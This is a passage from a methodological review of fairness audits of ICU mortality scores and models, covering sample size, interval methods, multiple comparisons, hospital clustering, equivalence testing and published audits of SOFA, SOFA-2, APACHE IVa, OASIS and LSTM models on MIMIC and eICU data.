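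*A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives sample-size formulas for sensitivity, the false-positive rate, predictive values and other measures. In its example, a model that predicts whether Americans earn more than $50,000 correctly identifies 79% of white high earners and 68% of Black high earners. An auditor would need 1,379 people to detect that gap, but only 855 to detect the gap in how often the model predicts a high income, because the second measure counts everyone, not just high earners.

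The tutorial also explains that a sample is best divided between groups in proportion to how variable the measure is in each. If death rates are equal, this means taking 47% of patients from a group with a sensitivity of 0.80 and 53% from a group with a sensitivity of 0.70. An auditor collecting new data can aim for this split, but MIMIC-IV already has seven white patients for each Black patient.

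Singh and colleagues also let the auditor set a tolerance and test whether the gap exceeds it, rather than whether the gap exceeds zero. This is often closer to what a hospital wants to know, but it requires a larger sample. If the true sensitivities are 0.80 and 0.70 and the tolerance is 0.05, the number of deaths needed per group rises from 290 to about 1,160. The tutorial leaves AUROC and audits of many groups to future work.

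### Intervals for very small groups

In *Beyond Demographic Balance*, a mortality model flagged 33 of the 41 Black patients in the test set who died, a sensitivity of 80%. Among Black women whose insurance was neither Medicare nor Medicaid, it flagged 2 of 5, or 40%. The paper reports uncertainty with Wilson intervals, which stay reliable when numbers are small. For an observed share *p* among *n* deaths, with *z* = 1.96, the 95% interval is

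$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

If a model flags 33 of 41 deaths in a group, the 95% Wilson interval for its sensitivity is 66% to 90%. If it flags 2 of 5, the interval is 12% to 77%, which is compatible with a model that misses 88% of deaths and with one that is almost as sensitive as average.

The more familiar interval, *p* plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly with so few deaths. For 2 of 5 it runs from −3% to 83%. For 5 of 5 it has zero width, which wrongly implies that five deaths are enough to be certain the model never misses one. Wilson's interval for 5 of 5 is 57% to 100%.

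Chance alone can produce a result like 2 of 5. A model that flags 80% of deaths in every group would flag two or fewer of five about 6% of the time. With only one death, no result could be evidence of a gap, because the same model would miss that patient one time in five. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates such limits for a simpler measure, the share of people who receive a negative prediction. It shows how extreme that share has to be at each group size to count as unfair under a statistical test.

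### What a held-out test set costs

Ellen and colleagues could use every patient because SOFA-2 is a fixed formula. A team that trains its own model has to keep some patients out of training and measure performance only on them. A test set of 20% of the cohort would include about 70 deaths among Black patients, 27 among Asian patients and 25 among Hispanic patients.

The table shows the smallest gap between each group and white patients that an audit would detect with 80% power. The calculation is this report's own and assumes an AUROC of 0.77 and a sensitivity of 0.80 for white patients.

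| | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, all patients | 0.045 | 0.072 | 0.070 |
| AUROC, 20% test set | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Sensitivity, all patients | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Sensitivity, 20% test set | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.27 |

Cutting the data to a fifth makes the smallest detectable gap a little over twice as large, because the gap grows by the square root of five. If a model flagged 80% of the white patients who die but only 52% of the Hispanic patients who die, an audit on the test set would still have a one-in-five chance of finding no significant difference.

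Cross-validation recovers much of the lost precision. The team divides the patients into five parts, trains five models, and tests each on the part it was not trained on, so every patient is tested once. The audit then measures the average of five models rather than the one a hospital would install, which is acceptable if the aim is to learn whether a type of model treats groups differently.

### Is 100 deaths enough?

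Many researchers use a rule of thumb that a validation study needs at least 100 patients with the event and 100 without it to estimate AUROC, and at least 200 of each to draw a calibration curve. Every ethnic group in the full MIMIC-IV cohort meets the AUROC minimum, but the Black, Hispanic and Asian groups all fall below it in a 20% test set.

Riley and colleagues call such rules a starting point but argue that they are not tailored to any particular model or setting. The precision of an estimate also depends on how widely the predicted risks are spread. Riley and colleagues recommend choosing how narrow each confidence interval should be and calculating the sample size from that. For AUROC, they suggest an interval no wider than 0.1.

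They apply this to a model that predicts whether people in hospital with COVID-19 will deteriorate. Estimating the AUROC takes 149 events, but estimating the calibration slope, which measures whether the predicted risks are too extreme or not extreme enough, takes 408. In their simulations with only 100 events, the calibration curves varied so much that the observed risk at the same predicted risk could differ by 20 to 25 percentage points. These numbers are specific to that model, but if an ICU mortality model required similar numbers, even the 349 deaths among Black patients would be too few to check its calibration well.

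The guidance concerns one population at a time, and comparing two groups is harder. By Hanley and McNeil's formula, the confidence interval for the AUROC of Hispanic patients in the full cohort just meets the target width of 0.1, but an audit would still miss a true AUROC gap of 0.05 about half the time. When a dataset's size is already fixed, Riley and colleagues advise calculating the expected precision before starting, which an auditor of MIMIC-IV can do from the counts above.

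### Many comparisons

An audit that compares five ethnic groups with white patients on three measures makes 15 comparisons. If the model treated every group equally and the comparisons were independent, testing each at the 5% significance level would give a 54% chance of at least one false alarm. The true chance is somewhat lower because the measures use the same patients.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% false-alarm rate by the number of comparisons. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) applies it after comparing each subgroup with all the other patients. The correction makes small groups even harder to audit. With 15 comparisons, the smallest detectable AUROC gap rises from 0.045 to 0.061 for Black patients and from 0.072 to 0.098 for Hispanic patients.

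A less strict option is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the gaps an audit reports. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) uses this method to recheck published gaps. Only nine of the 22 studies it assembled gave enough numbers for a test.

Picking out the largest gap is also risky, because estimates from small groups vary the most. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) looked for patient groups in which two types of model differ in how well they rank patients. Only 57 of its 156 subgroups had adequate statistical power, and the largest estimated difference had substantial uncertainty.

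### Borrowing strength from larger groups

Some statisticians try to improve estimates for small groups by using information from other patients. The simplest version, shrinkage, moves each group's result towards the overall one, and moves it further when the group is small. If the overall sensitivity is 80% and the auditor gives it the weight of ten deaths, the estimate for a group with 2 of 5 deaths flagged rises from 40% to 67%. This prevents alarm over five patients, but it also makes the real failures that the audit is meant to find look milder in small groups.

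In *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups*, Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023) audited a model that helped a health system in the American Midwest decide which COVID-19 patients to transfer to a special hospital. Because a transfer could change the outcome, they estimated error rates against the outcomes patients would have had without one. Their method starts from the model's error rate for everyone and adjusts it for each group, using models of how likely patients with given characteristics are to have the outcome and to belong to the group. It can also use records of patients who never received a prediction to model group membership.

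The method narrowed the interval considerably for Black patients, although the model had missed only 11 of them in the relevant data. For the roughly 55 American Indian and Alaska Native patients, the older method had produced an error rate of 100% with no interval. The new method gave a more plausible estimate, but its interval still ran from 0 to 1. Records from outside the study contributed almost nothing because the method gave them a weight of 0.004.

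The gain in precision depends on the assumption that, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, ethnicity gives no further information about the outcome. Wastvedt and colleagues found in simulations that their results held up when this assumption was false. The assumption is still questionable in an ICU audit, because one reason to audit is the worry that the same recorded measurements mean different things in different groups.

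### Clustering by hospital in eICU

If every eICU stay were an independent patient, eICU would give an audit far more statistical power than MIMIC-IV. At an AUROC of 0.77 and with the estimated deaths above, the audit could detect AUROC gaps relative to white patients of about 0.02 for Black patients, 0.03 for Hispanic patients and 0.05 for Asian patients.

The stays are not independent, because patients in the same hospital share its staff, equipment and record-keeping habits. Ethnic groups are also spread unevenly across hospitals. Tan and colleagues list the 12 eICU hospitals with more than 2,000 stays. Black patients account for 1,352 of 2,580 stays at one of them and 42 of 2,529 at another. Four of the 12 hospitals account for 69% of Black patients' stays but 36% of all stays.

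A gap between ethnic groups in eICU may therefore be a gap between hospitals. If a model works badly at the hospital with 1,352 stays by Black patients, perhaps because its staff record vital signs less often, the model will look worse for Black patients overall, even if it treats Black and white patients there identically. *A Common Longitudinal Intensive Care Unit data Format (CLIF)* reports that one mortality model's AUROC ranged from 0.74 to 0.81 across eight US health systems, where the share of Black patients ranged from 7% to 66%.

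Clustering also reduces the amount of information in the data. For a measure such as sensitivity, statisticians often estimate the loss with the design effect:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

The design effect is 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of deaths per hospital and *ρ* measures how alike patients in the same hospital are, from 0 (no more alike than patients at different hospitals) to 1 (identical). Dividing the number of deaths by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent deaths. If *ρ* is 0.05 and 122 Black patients died at the hospital with 1,352 stays (about 9%), the design effect is 7.05. Those deaths then give an auditor as much information about American hospitals in general as 17 deaths at 17 different hospitals would. At this value of *ρ*, the deaths at one hospital can never be equivalent to more than 20 independent deaths, however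 many patients it has.

The loss is smaller when the auditor compares Black and white patients within the same hospital, because many of the hospital's peculiarities affect both groups. This works only in hospitals with enough patients from each group. An auditor can also bootstrap whole hospitals instead of individual patients, so that the interval reflects differences between hospitals.

Repeated stays by the same patient also limit what an audit can detect. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* examined 416 models that read chest X-rays, and some patients had more than one X-ray. Resampling patients instead of images gave larger estimates of the gaps expected from chance alone, by a median of 15% for AUROC and 44% for sensitivity, and more than doubled them for the false-positive rate.

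### Why "no significant difference" does not mean equal

A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if there were no gap between groups. A non-significant result can occur because the groups are equal or because there were too few deaths to detect a gap. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) point out that the reported result looks the same in both cases. They tested their auditing method, *KAISEN*, on synthetic patients and found that how often a gap reached significance depended less on its raw size than on its size relative to the smallest gap the data could detect.

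Some published studies treat a non-significant difference between groups as evidence of equity. *A 12-hospital prospective evaluation of a clinical decision support prognostic algorithm*, which covers patients with suspected COVID-19, reports that its model "performed equitably" across gender and ethnic groups. The AUROC was 0.94 for Black patients and 0.82 for white patients, but the difference was not significant. The interval for Black patients ran from 0.82 to 1.0.

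Small groups also limit what research on care gaps can detect. *The impact of ethnic background on ICU care and outcome in sepsis* used eICU to compare death rates after sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It found no ethnic disparities and concluded that unequal outcomes were a matter for public health rather than critical care. Its data included 14,124 white patients but only 146 Native American patients. If the death rate was 15% among white patients, it would have had to be about 25% among Native American patients for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

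An equivalence test reverses the starting assumption. The auditor chooses a margin, the largest gap that would not matter in practice, and assumes that the true gap is at least that large. The usual method, TOST (two one-sided tests), uses one test to rule out that the model is worse for the group by the margin or more, and another to rule out that it is better by the margin or more. If both possibilities are ruled out at the 5% level, the auditor can call the performance equivalent. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies within the margin.

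*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026), which concerns prices set by insurers and lenders, argues that this rightly puts the burden of proof on the company that controls the system. It adds a verdict of "Insufficient Information" for intervals too wide to fall entirely inside or outside the margin. Singh and colleagues similarly suggest that a developer auditing its own model may want to reverse the hypotheses so that it can conclude the model is fair.

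With a margin of 0.05, the verdict for Asian patients in the MIMIC-IV cohort would be insufficient information. Ellen and colleagues' 95% interval for the AUROC gap between Asian and white patients runs from −0.08 to 0.01, so it includes both zero and gaps larger than the margin.

A perfectly fair model would often fail an equivalence test for small groups. If the true AUROC gap were zero and the margin were 0.05, the model would pass at least 86% of the time for Black patients in the whole cohort, but only between a quarter and half of the time for Hispanic and Asian patients, depending on whether one uses Hanley and McNeil's formula or Newcombe's.

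The requirement is even stricter for sensitivity. If a model flags 80% of deaths in both groups, showing that the two sensitivities are within 5 percentage points of each other takes about 1,100 deaths in each group, or about 550 in the smaller group if the other is very large. None of the Black, Hispanic and Asian groups in the MIMIC-IV cohort has that many deaths. The Black and Hispanic groups in eICU probably have enough, unless clustering by hospital raises the requirement above their totals.

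## Audits of severity scores

Severity scores are fixed formulas, so an audit can use every eligible stay in a database. The results also matter outside research because, during the COVID-19 pandemic, many American states planned to use one of these scores, SOFA, to decide who would get a ventilator or ICU bed if hospitals ran out.

### What the scores measure

SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) gives 0 to 4 points for each of six organ systems, for a total of 0 to 24. The inputs include blood pressure, blood oxygen, platelet count and creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Experts designed SOFA in the 1990s to describe organ failure in sepsis, and doctors later began using it to predict death. SOFA-2, published in October 2025 in *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score*, keeps the six organ systems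 but revises the thresholds and accounts for modern organ support. OASIS (Oxford Acute Severity of Illness Score) combines ten variables from the first 24 hours, including age, time in hospital before the ICU, and whether the admission was elective. It needs no laboratory tests. APACHE IVa uses 142 variables, including age, chronic illness and the admission diagnosis.

APACHE IVa and OASIS produce a probability of death, but SOFA and SOFA-2 produce only points. An auditor checking the calibration of SOFA or SOFA-2 therefore has to convert the points into risks or compare the death rates of patients with similar scores.

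### APACHE IVa, OASIS and SOFA in two databases

In 2021 Sarkar, Martin and colleagues audited three of these scores in *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities*. They tested APACHE IVa on eICU, OASIS on MIMIC-III (the predecessor of MIMIC-IV), and SOFA on both. The outcome was death in hospital. They excluded patients younger than 16 or older than 89, patients without a valid prediction, and patients whose ethnicity was unknown or outside the four groups they compared. There were too few Native American patients to include, with 946 in eICU and 57 in MIMIC-III.

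This left 43,823 admissions in MIMIC-III and 122,919 in eICU. The eICU admissions are only 61% of that database's stays, mainly because many stays have no APACHE prediction.

The table shows the results for APACHE IVa and OASIS. The standardised mortality ratio (SMR) is the number of deaths divided by the number the score predicted, so a ratio below 1 means the score predicted too many. The predicted deaths come from the study's preprint.

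| | AUROC, eICU | Deaths / predicted, eICU | SMR, eICU | AUROC, MIMIC-III | Deaths / predicted, MIMIC-III | SMR, MIMIC-III |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.86 | 8,732 / 11,456 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 4,114 / 5,081 | 0.81 |
| Black | 0.87 | 1,219 / 1,813 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 443 / 657 | 0.67 |
| Hispanic | 0.89 | 442 / 608 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 134 / 210 | 0.64 |
| Asian | 0.86 | 169 / 220 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 156 / 165 | 0.95 |

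The AUROCs show no consistent disadvantage for any group. In eICU they differed significantly between groups (p = 0.016), but by at most 0.03, and the AUROC was highest for Hispanic patients. In MIMIC-III the differences were not significant (p = 0.85).

Calibration was worse. Both scores predicted too many deaths in every group, possibly because ICU care has improved since their developers collected the data. Sarkar and colleagues point out that such a drift should affect all groups equally, but the overprediction differed between groups. If each score were rescaled to predict the right number of deaths among white patients, APACHE IVa would still predict 13% too many deaths among Black patients in eICU, and OASIS 20% too many in MIMIC-III. For Hispanic patients, the excess would be 5% in eICU and 27% in MIMIC-III. The difference from white patients was significant in both databases for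 Black patients, but only in MIMIC-III for Hispanic patients.

These errors can distort comparisons between hospitals as well as decisions about patients. If a score predicts too many deaths among Black patients, an ICU that treats mostly Black patients will seem to save more lives than an equally good ICU that treats mostly white patients.

Sarkar and colleagues compared death rates within three bands of SOFA scores. In the 0 to 7 band, 5.6% of Black patients and 7.9% of white patients died in MIMIC-III, compared with 5.2% and 6.1% in eICU. In the 8 to 11 band, where some state guidelines proposed reviewing whether to continue treatment, the death rates in MIMIC-III were 24.4% for Black patients and 28.5% for white patients, but the differences between ethnic groups in eICU were small and not significant. Above 11 points, the differences were not significant in either database, although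 Black patients in eICU still died somewhat less often than white patients (49.5% against 54.8%).

### SOFA-2 in MIMIC-IV

Ellen and colleagues audited SOFA-2 on the 64,015 first ICU stays described earlier, using the worst value for each organ system in the first 24 hours. They fitted a simple model to convert points into a probability of ICU death. Because they fitted it on the same patients, the average prediction matches the overall death rate, and the useful result is how far each group's predicted risk differs from its observed death rate.

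Each AUROC gap in the table is relative to the first row of its block. The last column converts the published calibration intercepts into the percentage difference between each group's actual and predicted odds of death.

| | AUROC (95% interval) | Gap in AUROC (95% interval) | Actual odds of death against predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.77 (0.76 to 0.78) | | 16% lower |
| Black | 0.79 (0.77 to 0.82) | 0.03 (0.00 to 0.05) | 10% lower |
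| Hispanic | 0.76 (0.72 to 0.81) | 0.00 (−0.05 to 0.04) | 23% lower |
| Asian | 0.74 (0.69 to 0.78) | −0.03 (−0.08 to 0.01) | 3% higher |
| Age 18–44 | 0.85 (0.83 to 0.87) | | 36% lower |
| Age 45–64 | 0.80 (0.79 to 0.82) | −0.05 (−0.07 to −0.02) | 27% lower |
| Age 65–74 | 0.75 (0.74 to 0.77) | −0.10 (−0.13 to −0.07) | 8% lower |
| Age 75 and over | 0.72 (0.70 to 0.73) | −0.14 (−0.16 to −0.11) | 48% higher |
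| English speakers | 0.77 (0.76 to 0.77) | | 1% lower |
| Other languages | 0.73 (0.70 to 0.76) | −0.04 (−0.07 to −0.01) | as predicted |

None of the AUROC gaps between white patients and the other three ethnic groups is significant. White, Black and Hispanic patients all died less often than predicted, because the model's fit included patients of unknown ethnicity, whose high death rate raised every prediction. Comparing the groups with one another is therefore more informative. SOFA-2 overpredicted deaths slightly more for white patients than for Black patients, the opposite of what Sarkar and colleagues found for SOFA.

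Age made far more difference than ethnicity. SOFA-2 does not include age, and at a score of 10 points, 19.3% of the youngest group died compared with 24.5% of the oldest. The score was also worse at ranking older patients by risk. Ellen and colleagues suggest that frailty and chronic illness matter more in old age, and that some older patients die after a decision to withdraw life support, which first-day measurements cannot predict. Black patients were younger than white patients in both MIMIC-III and eICU. If the same is true in MIMIC-IV, age may explain some of Black patients' slightly higher AUROC.

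The gap was statistically significant for patients who spoke a language other than English but not for Asian patients. The two gaps are nearly the same size, and the test results differ largely because 414 patients died in the first group and only 133 in the second. Ellen and colleagues suggest that language barriers may affect how staff document a patient's condition.

A published score also leaves some choices to the person who calculates it. SOFA-2 gives a point for drug treatment of delirium but does not list the drugs, so Ellen and colleagues drew up a list with critical care doctors. Like the developers of SOFA-2, they gave any organ system without a measurement zero points, the score for normal function. For the liver, 58% of patients had no measurement and were scored this way. According to *Data Stream and Hospital-Level Variation in Intensive Care Unit Vital-Sign Record Density*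 (2026), only 43.5% of stays in MIMIC-IV and 37.1% in eICU have a first-day result for bilirubin, the blood test that SOFA uses to assess the liver. If doctors order that test less often for one group, that group's scores will be too low.

Such choices may explain why *Does the SOFA-2 score improve mortality prediction compared to SOFA-1* reports an AUROC of 0.829 for ICU deaths among 65,366 patients in MIMIC-IV, while Ellen and colleagues report 0.77 for almost the same patients. This difference is larger than any ethnic gap in the table. Ellen and colleagues also left out stays shorter than six hours, which may account for part of the difference.

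### SOFA in multi-hospital studies

Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, also used eICU, so their results are not independent of the eICU results above. They used a different design, comparing only Black and white patients, keeping only hospitals with at least ten of each, and estimating the difference within hospitals. A gap in their results therefore cannot come from Black patients being treated at different hospitals. The analysis covered 111,885 ICU encounters at 118 hospitals.

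Black and white patients had the same median SOFA score, 4, but Miller and colleagues found that, overall, Black patients had 2% lower odds of death than white patients with the same score. The difference was much larger among the least ill patients, those with 0 to 5 points, who would get the highest priority in a shortage under a set of rules from Pennsylvania. In this group, 2.7% of Black patients and 3.8% of white patients died, and within hospitals the odds of death were 35% lower for Black patients. Among patients with 9 to 11 points, a slightly higher share of Black patients than white patients died (26.2% against 23.8%), though that difference could be due to chance.

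Miller and colleagues then found that raising the cut-offs by two points for Black patients made the two groups' odds of death about equal. Without that change, in a severe shortage, the Pennsylvania rules would wrongly deny top priority in 2,601 of the 16,688 encounters with Black patients (15.6%).

*Equitably allocating resources during crises* (Ashana, Anesi and colleagues, 2021) studied 113,158 patients with sepsis or acute respiratory failure at 27 hospitals, 24.4% of them Black. SOFA had an AUROC of 0.68, and it overestimated deaths among Black patients and underestimated them among white patients. LAPS2, a score based on laboratory tests, had an AUROC of 0.76 and made smaller errors in the same directions. In a simulation, SOFA wrongly kept 9.4% of all Black patients out of the top-priority category. *Racial Bias in Mortality Prediction Scores*, an account by one of the researchers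 published by Penn LDI, reports that these patients were about four in five of the Black patients whom the rules placed in lower categories.

There is much less evidence about GOSSIS-1, a newer score that its developers built from eICU and a similar database from Australia and New Zealand. *Raising awareness of potential biases in medical machine learning*, by Hochheiser, Klug and colleagues, describes a datathon in February 2024 in which five teams had about a day and a half to look for bias in the score. The organisers offered the eICU data, but the teams instead used a public competition dataset and synthetic records from a Pittsburgh health system. Three teams raised concerns about differences in calibration between groups, but none found clear bias and only one ran a statistical test. The paper gives no performance figures by ethnicity, so the datathon is not evidence for or against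 bias in GOSSIS-1. An audit on eICU would somewhat overstate the score's performance, because its developers used those patients.

### Testing the explanations

Researchers have proposed several reasons why SOFA might overpredict deaths among Black patients, and the studies make it possible to test some of them.

The most common explanation is creatinine. Black patients have higher creatinine on average than white patients with the same kidney function, and they are more likely to have chronic kidney disease. SOFA does not use a patient's usual creatinine level, so it gives the same points for long-standing kidney disease as for new kidney failure. In *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Intensive Care Unit Scoring Systems' Performance*, El-wadia, Karim and colleagues (2026) found that common ICU scores consistently overestimated deaths among patients on long-term dialysis. They found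 almost no data on milder chronic kidney disease, with only 51 such patients in 12 studies.

Some of the results on race fit this explanation. Miller and colleagues found that Black patients had 9% lower odds of death than white patients with the same kidney points, but found no significant difference for lung, liver, heart or brain points. Ashana and colleagues found that dropping creatinine from SOFA reduced the racial miscalibration. But creatinine cannot explain the whole gap. The gap remained when Miller and colleagues excluded patients who had received dialysis, and OASIS, which does not use creatinine, had one of the largest gaps in MIMIC-III. OASIS does use urine output, so kidney disease could still affect it.

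Age may also explain some of the overprediction for Black patients, since SOFA ignores it and Black patients in eICU were almost eight years younger on average than white patients. *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* (Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) added age to SOFA for patients on life support at 22 hospitals around Chicago and St. Louis, most of them with COVID-19. At the Chicago hospitals, where the researchers built the model, 20.5% of Black patients' episodes of life support ended in death. SOFA alone predicted 23.6% and SOFA with age predicted 22.7%, so adding age removed a little under a third of the error. At the St. Louis hospitals it removed only about an eighth. APACHE IVa and OASIS both include age, and they still overpredicted deaths more for Black patients.

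Sarkar and colleagues suggested that Black and Hispanic patients might have less chronic disease because they were younger. Miller and colleagues found the reverse for Black patients in eICU, who had a higher average score on an index of chronic illness (0.91 against 0.71). When they adjusted for age, chronic illness and admission diagnosis, the difference between Black and white patients shrank but remained significant. In contrast, *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes*, a study of COVID-19 patients in one academic health system, found that a similar adjustment removed the difference. Black patients had 27% lower odds of death than white patients before adjustment and 9% higher odds afterwards. The interval for the adjusted figure ran from 23% lower to 54% higher, so the study rules out a gap as large as the original one but not one slightly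 smaller.

Limits on treatment could also matter, because a patient with a do-not-resuscitate order may die at a score that another patient would survive. In eICU, 9.7% of white patients had some limit on their care, compared with 5.6% of Black patients. Miller and colleagues repeated their analysis with only patients receiving full treatment, and the difference persisted.

Groups may also differ in who reaches the ICU. If people with poor access to ordinary care come to the ICU with problems that earlier treatment would have prevented, they may survive more often than their measurements suggest. *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity* (2025) reports figures from Australia and New Zealand that are at least compatible with this. Indigenous patients had a median age 16 years lower than other patients, and 69% of them were medical rather than surgical admissions, compared with 45%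 of the others. APACHE III, an older version of the score, predicted an average risk of death of 14% for Indigenous patients and 12% for the others, but the actual death rates were 7.9% and 7.5%. An audit cannot test this explanation with ICU records alone, because they omit patients who never reached the ICU.

### One hospital and many hospitals

Severity scores overpredicted deaths among Black patients in Boston between 2001 and 2012, across the eICU hospitals, and in the separate data of Ashana and colleagues. The evidence about Hispanic patients is weaker. Among patients with 0 to 7 SOFA points in MIMIC-III, 4.7% of Hispanic patients died compared with 7.9% of white patients, but in eICU the figures were 5.8% and 6.1%. An auditor with only the Boston data would have reported a large gap that nearly disappears in the larger eICU database.

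The disagreement between the MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV audits is harder to explain, because both databases come from the same hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess. The intervals that Ellen and colleagues published imply that Black patients' odds of death relative to prediction were about 8% higher than white patients', with a rough 95% interval from 4% lower to 22% higher. In the lowest SOFA band, Black patients' odds of death were about 31% lower than white patients' in MIMIC-III and 16% lower in eICU. The measures are not identical, but both figures lie well outside that interval, so chance is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

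The two audits differ in the version of the score, the years they cover and the outcome. SOFA-2's new thresholds may have removed some of the problem, although the score still uses creatinine. The outcome may matter as much, because Sarkar and colleagues counted all deaths in hospital, while Ellen and colleagues counted only deaths in the ICU or within six hours of leaving it. If white patients more often move to an ordinary ward for comfort care and die there, counting only ICU deaths would hide part of the difference. The death rates are consistent with this. In MIMIC-III, 11.4% of white patients and 9.1% of Black patients died in hospital, while in MIMIC-IV, 6.0% of each group died in the ICU.

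An auditor could distinguish between these explanations by calculating both versions of SOFA for the same patients in MIMIC-IV and eICU and testing each version against ICU deaths and hospital deaths. This would be fairly easy in MIMIC-IV because Ellen and colleagues have published their code. It would be harder in eICU because only a third of stays have a first-day record of how much oxygen the patient was breathing, which both versions need to score the lungs.

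## Audits of trained prediction models

Audits of trained models include far fewer deaths in each ethnic group than audits of severity scores, because they can use only held-out patients, usually 10% to 30% of the data.

### Two early audits

Röösli and colleagues picked the MIMIC-III mortality model of Harutyunyan and colleagues because dozens of teams had used it as a benchmark without reporting any fairness check. The model is an LSTM, a neural network that reads measurements in time order. Röösli's team tested it on held-out MIMIC-III patients and then, without retraining it, on 6,407 ICU stays at Stanford. They also trained a new copy on part of the Stanford data and tested it on the rest.

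| | Held-out MIMIC-III patients | Same model at Stanford | Retrained at Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death rate | 11.6% | 10.2% | 10.2% |
| Death rate among Black patients | 9.7% | 9.3% | 7.3% |
| AUROC | 0.861 | 0.827 | 0.872 |
| Sensitivity at a 50% cut-off | 25.5% | 18.6% | 18.4% |

The model ranked Black patients less accurately than white patients in all three tests, not only in the retrained version. Patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, also had worse predictions than privately insured patients in the first and third tests. In the first, the two groups had almost the same death rate (8.5% and 8.3%).

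A shortage of Black patients in the training data does not explain the gap well. MIMIC-III had more stays by Black patients (2,016) than by Hispanic (679) or Asian (492) patients, yet at Stanford the model did slightly better for Hispanic and Asian patients than for white patients.

The evidence is stronger for the second test than for the third. The Stanford data include 354 stays by Black patients, about 33 of which ended in death. By Hanley and McNeil's formula, that is enough to reliably detect only a large AUROC gap relative to white patients, of about 0.14 or more. If the retrained model's test set was a fifth of the data, it had about five deaths among Black patients. Each death would then account for a fifth of the group's AUROC, so one badly ranked patient could lower it by up to 0.2.

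In *Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset*, Meng, Trinh and colleagues (2022) carried out the first broad audit on MIMIC-IV, using the early version 0.4. They selected 43,005 first ICU stays, trained five neural networks on the first 24 hours of data from 60% of them, and tested the networks on another 20%, or about 8,600 stays. They report a death rate of about 7%, which implies roughly 600 deaths in the test set.

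Meng and colleagues compared groups by ethnicity, gender, marital status, age and insurance. Overall AUROC ranged from 0.900 to 0.955 across networks, and the lowest AUROC in any group ranged from 0.832 to 0.918. They concluded that the models were "in general fair", particularly across ethnic groups, and found larger gaps by age.

Their summary table has no confidence intervals, and they left out patients with unclear attributes, such as an unknown ethnicity. This exclusion matters because patients of unknown ethnicity had by far the highest death rate in the MIMIC-IV cohort of Ellen and colleagues. Among patients with blood cancers or cancer that had spread, the AUROC for the smallest group was 0.546 with one network and 0.862 with another. Such a large difference on the same patients suggests that the group was too small for a reliable estimate.

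Meng and colleagues also found that groups with higher death rates had lower AUROCs (correlation −0.92). A higher death rate does not by itself lower an AUROC, so something else must link the two. The most likely explanation is age, since older patients die more often and SOFA-2 also ranked their risk less accurately. An auditor who finds a lower AUROC in one ethnic group should therefore check whether its patients are older.

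The two audits disagree about Black patients, but they also tested different models on different patients. Röösli and colleagues tested a model that used 17 physiological variables from the first 48 hours. Meng and colleagues used 164 variables from the first 24 hours, including ethnicity, and their patients had about half the death rate. Fairness studies vary substantially in their patients, outcomes, protected attributes and criteria, according to *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025), as cited in *Beyond Demographic Balance*.

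### Thirty intersections and 494 deaths

*Beyond Demographic Balance*, published in October 2026, divides patients much more finely. The team trained an LSTM on 17,883 ICU stays from MIMIC-IV and tested it on 4,400, of which 494 ended in death. Combining five ethnic categories, two genders and three types of insurance gives 30 intersections, which range from 9 to 817 patients. Deaths per intersection range from 1 to 101, with a median of 5, and 13 of the intersections have 26 deaths combined.

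The team retrained the model's final layers on equal numbers of stays from every intersectional group, then calculated the sensitivities. At a cut-off of 50%, sensitivity was 0.805 for Black patients overall but varied widely among subgroups. Among Black women who died, the model flagged 17 of the 18 on Medicare, the public insurance mainly for people over 65 (0.944), and 2 of the 5 with neither Medicare nor Medicaid (0.400).

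Both of these intersections look reasonably large, with more than 100 patients each. The team's main analysis required at least 100 patients and at least five deaths, but five deaths is a weak minimum. The team warns that the 0.400 is imprecise.

The difference between 17 of 18 and 2 of 5 is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.02 by Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts). But it is the largest difference between any two of the three intersections of Black patients with at least five deaths, and correcting for the three possible comparisons raises the p-value to 0.06. The paper lists 17 intersections with at least five deaths, which makes 136 possible pairs, so a few differences this large would turn up even if the model were equally sensitive for everyone.

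The published counts can support some other contrasts. The intervals below use Newcombe's method for the difference between two proportions, without correcting for multiple comparisons.

| Contrast | Measure | Result | Gap in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and white patients | Sensitivity | 33 of 41 and 227 of 304 | 6 (−9 to 16) |
| Black women on Medicare and those with neither Medicare nor Medicaid | Sensitivity | 17 of 18 and 2 of 5 | 54 (12 to 83) |
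| White men on Medicare and white women with neither | Sensitivity | 79 of 101 and 28 of 41 | 10 (−5 to 27) |
| White men on Medicare and white women with neither | False-positive rate | 23.0% and 15.3% | 8 (3 to 12) |
| "Other" ethnicity and white | Sensitivity | At least 109 of 116 and 227 of 304 | At least 19 (12 to 25) |
| "Other" ethnicity and white | False-positive rate | 28.2% and 20.6% | 8 (4 to 12) |

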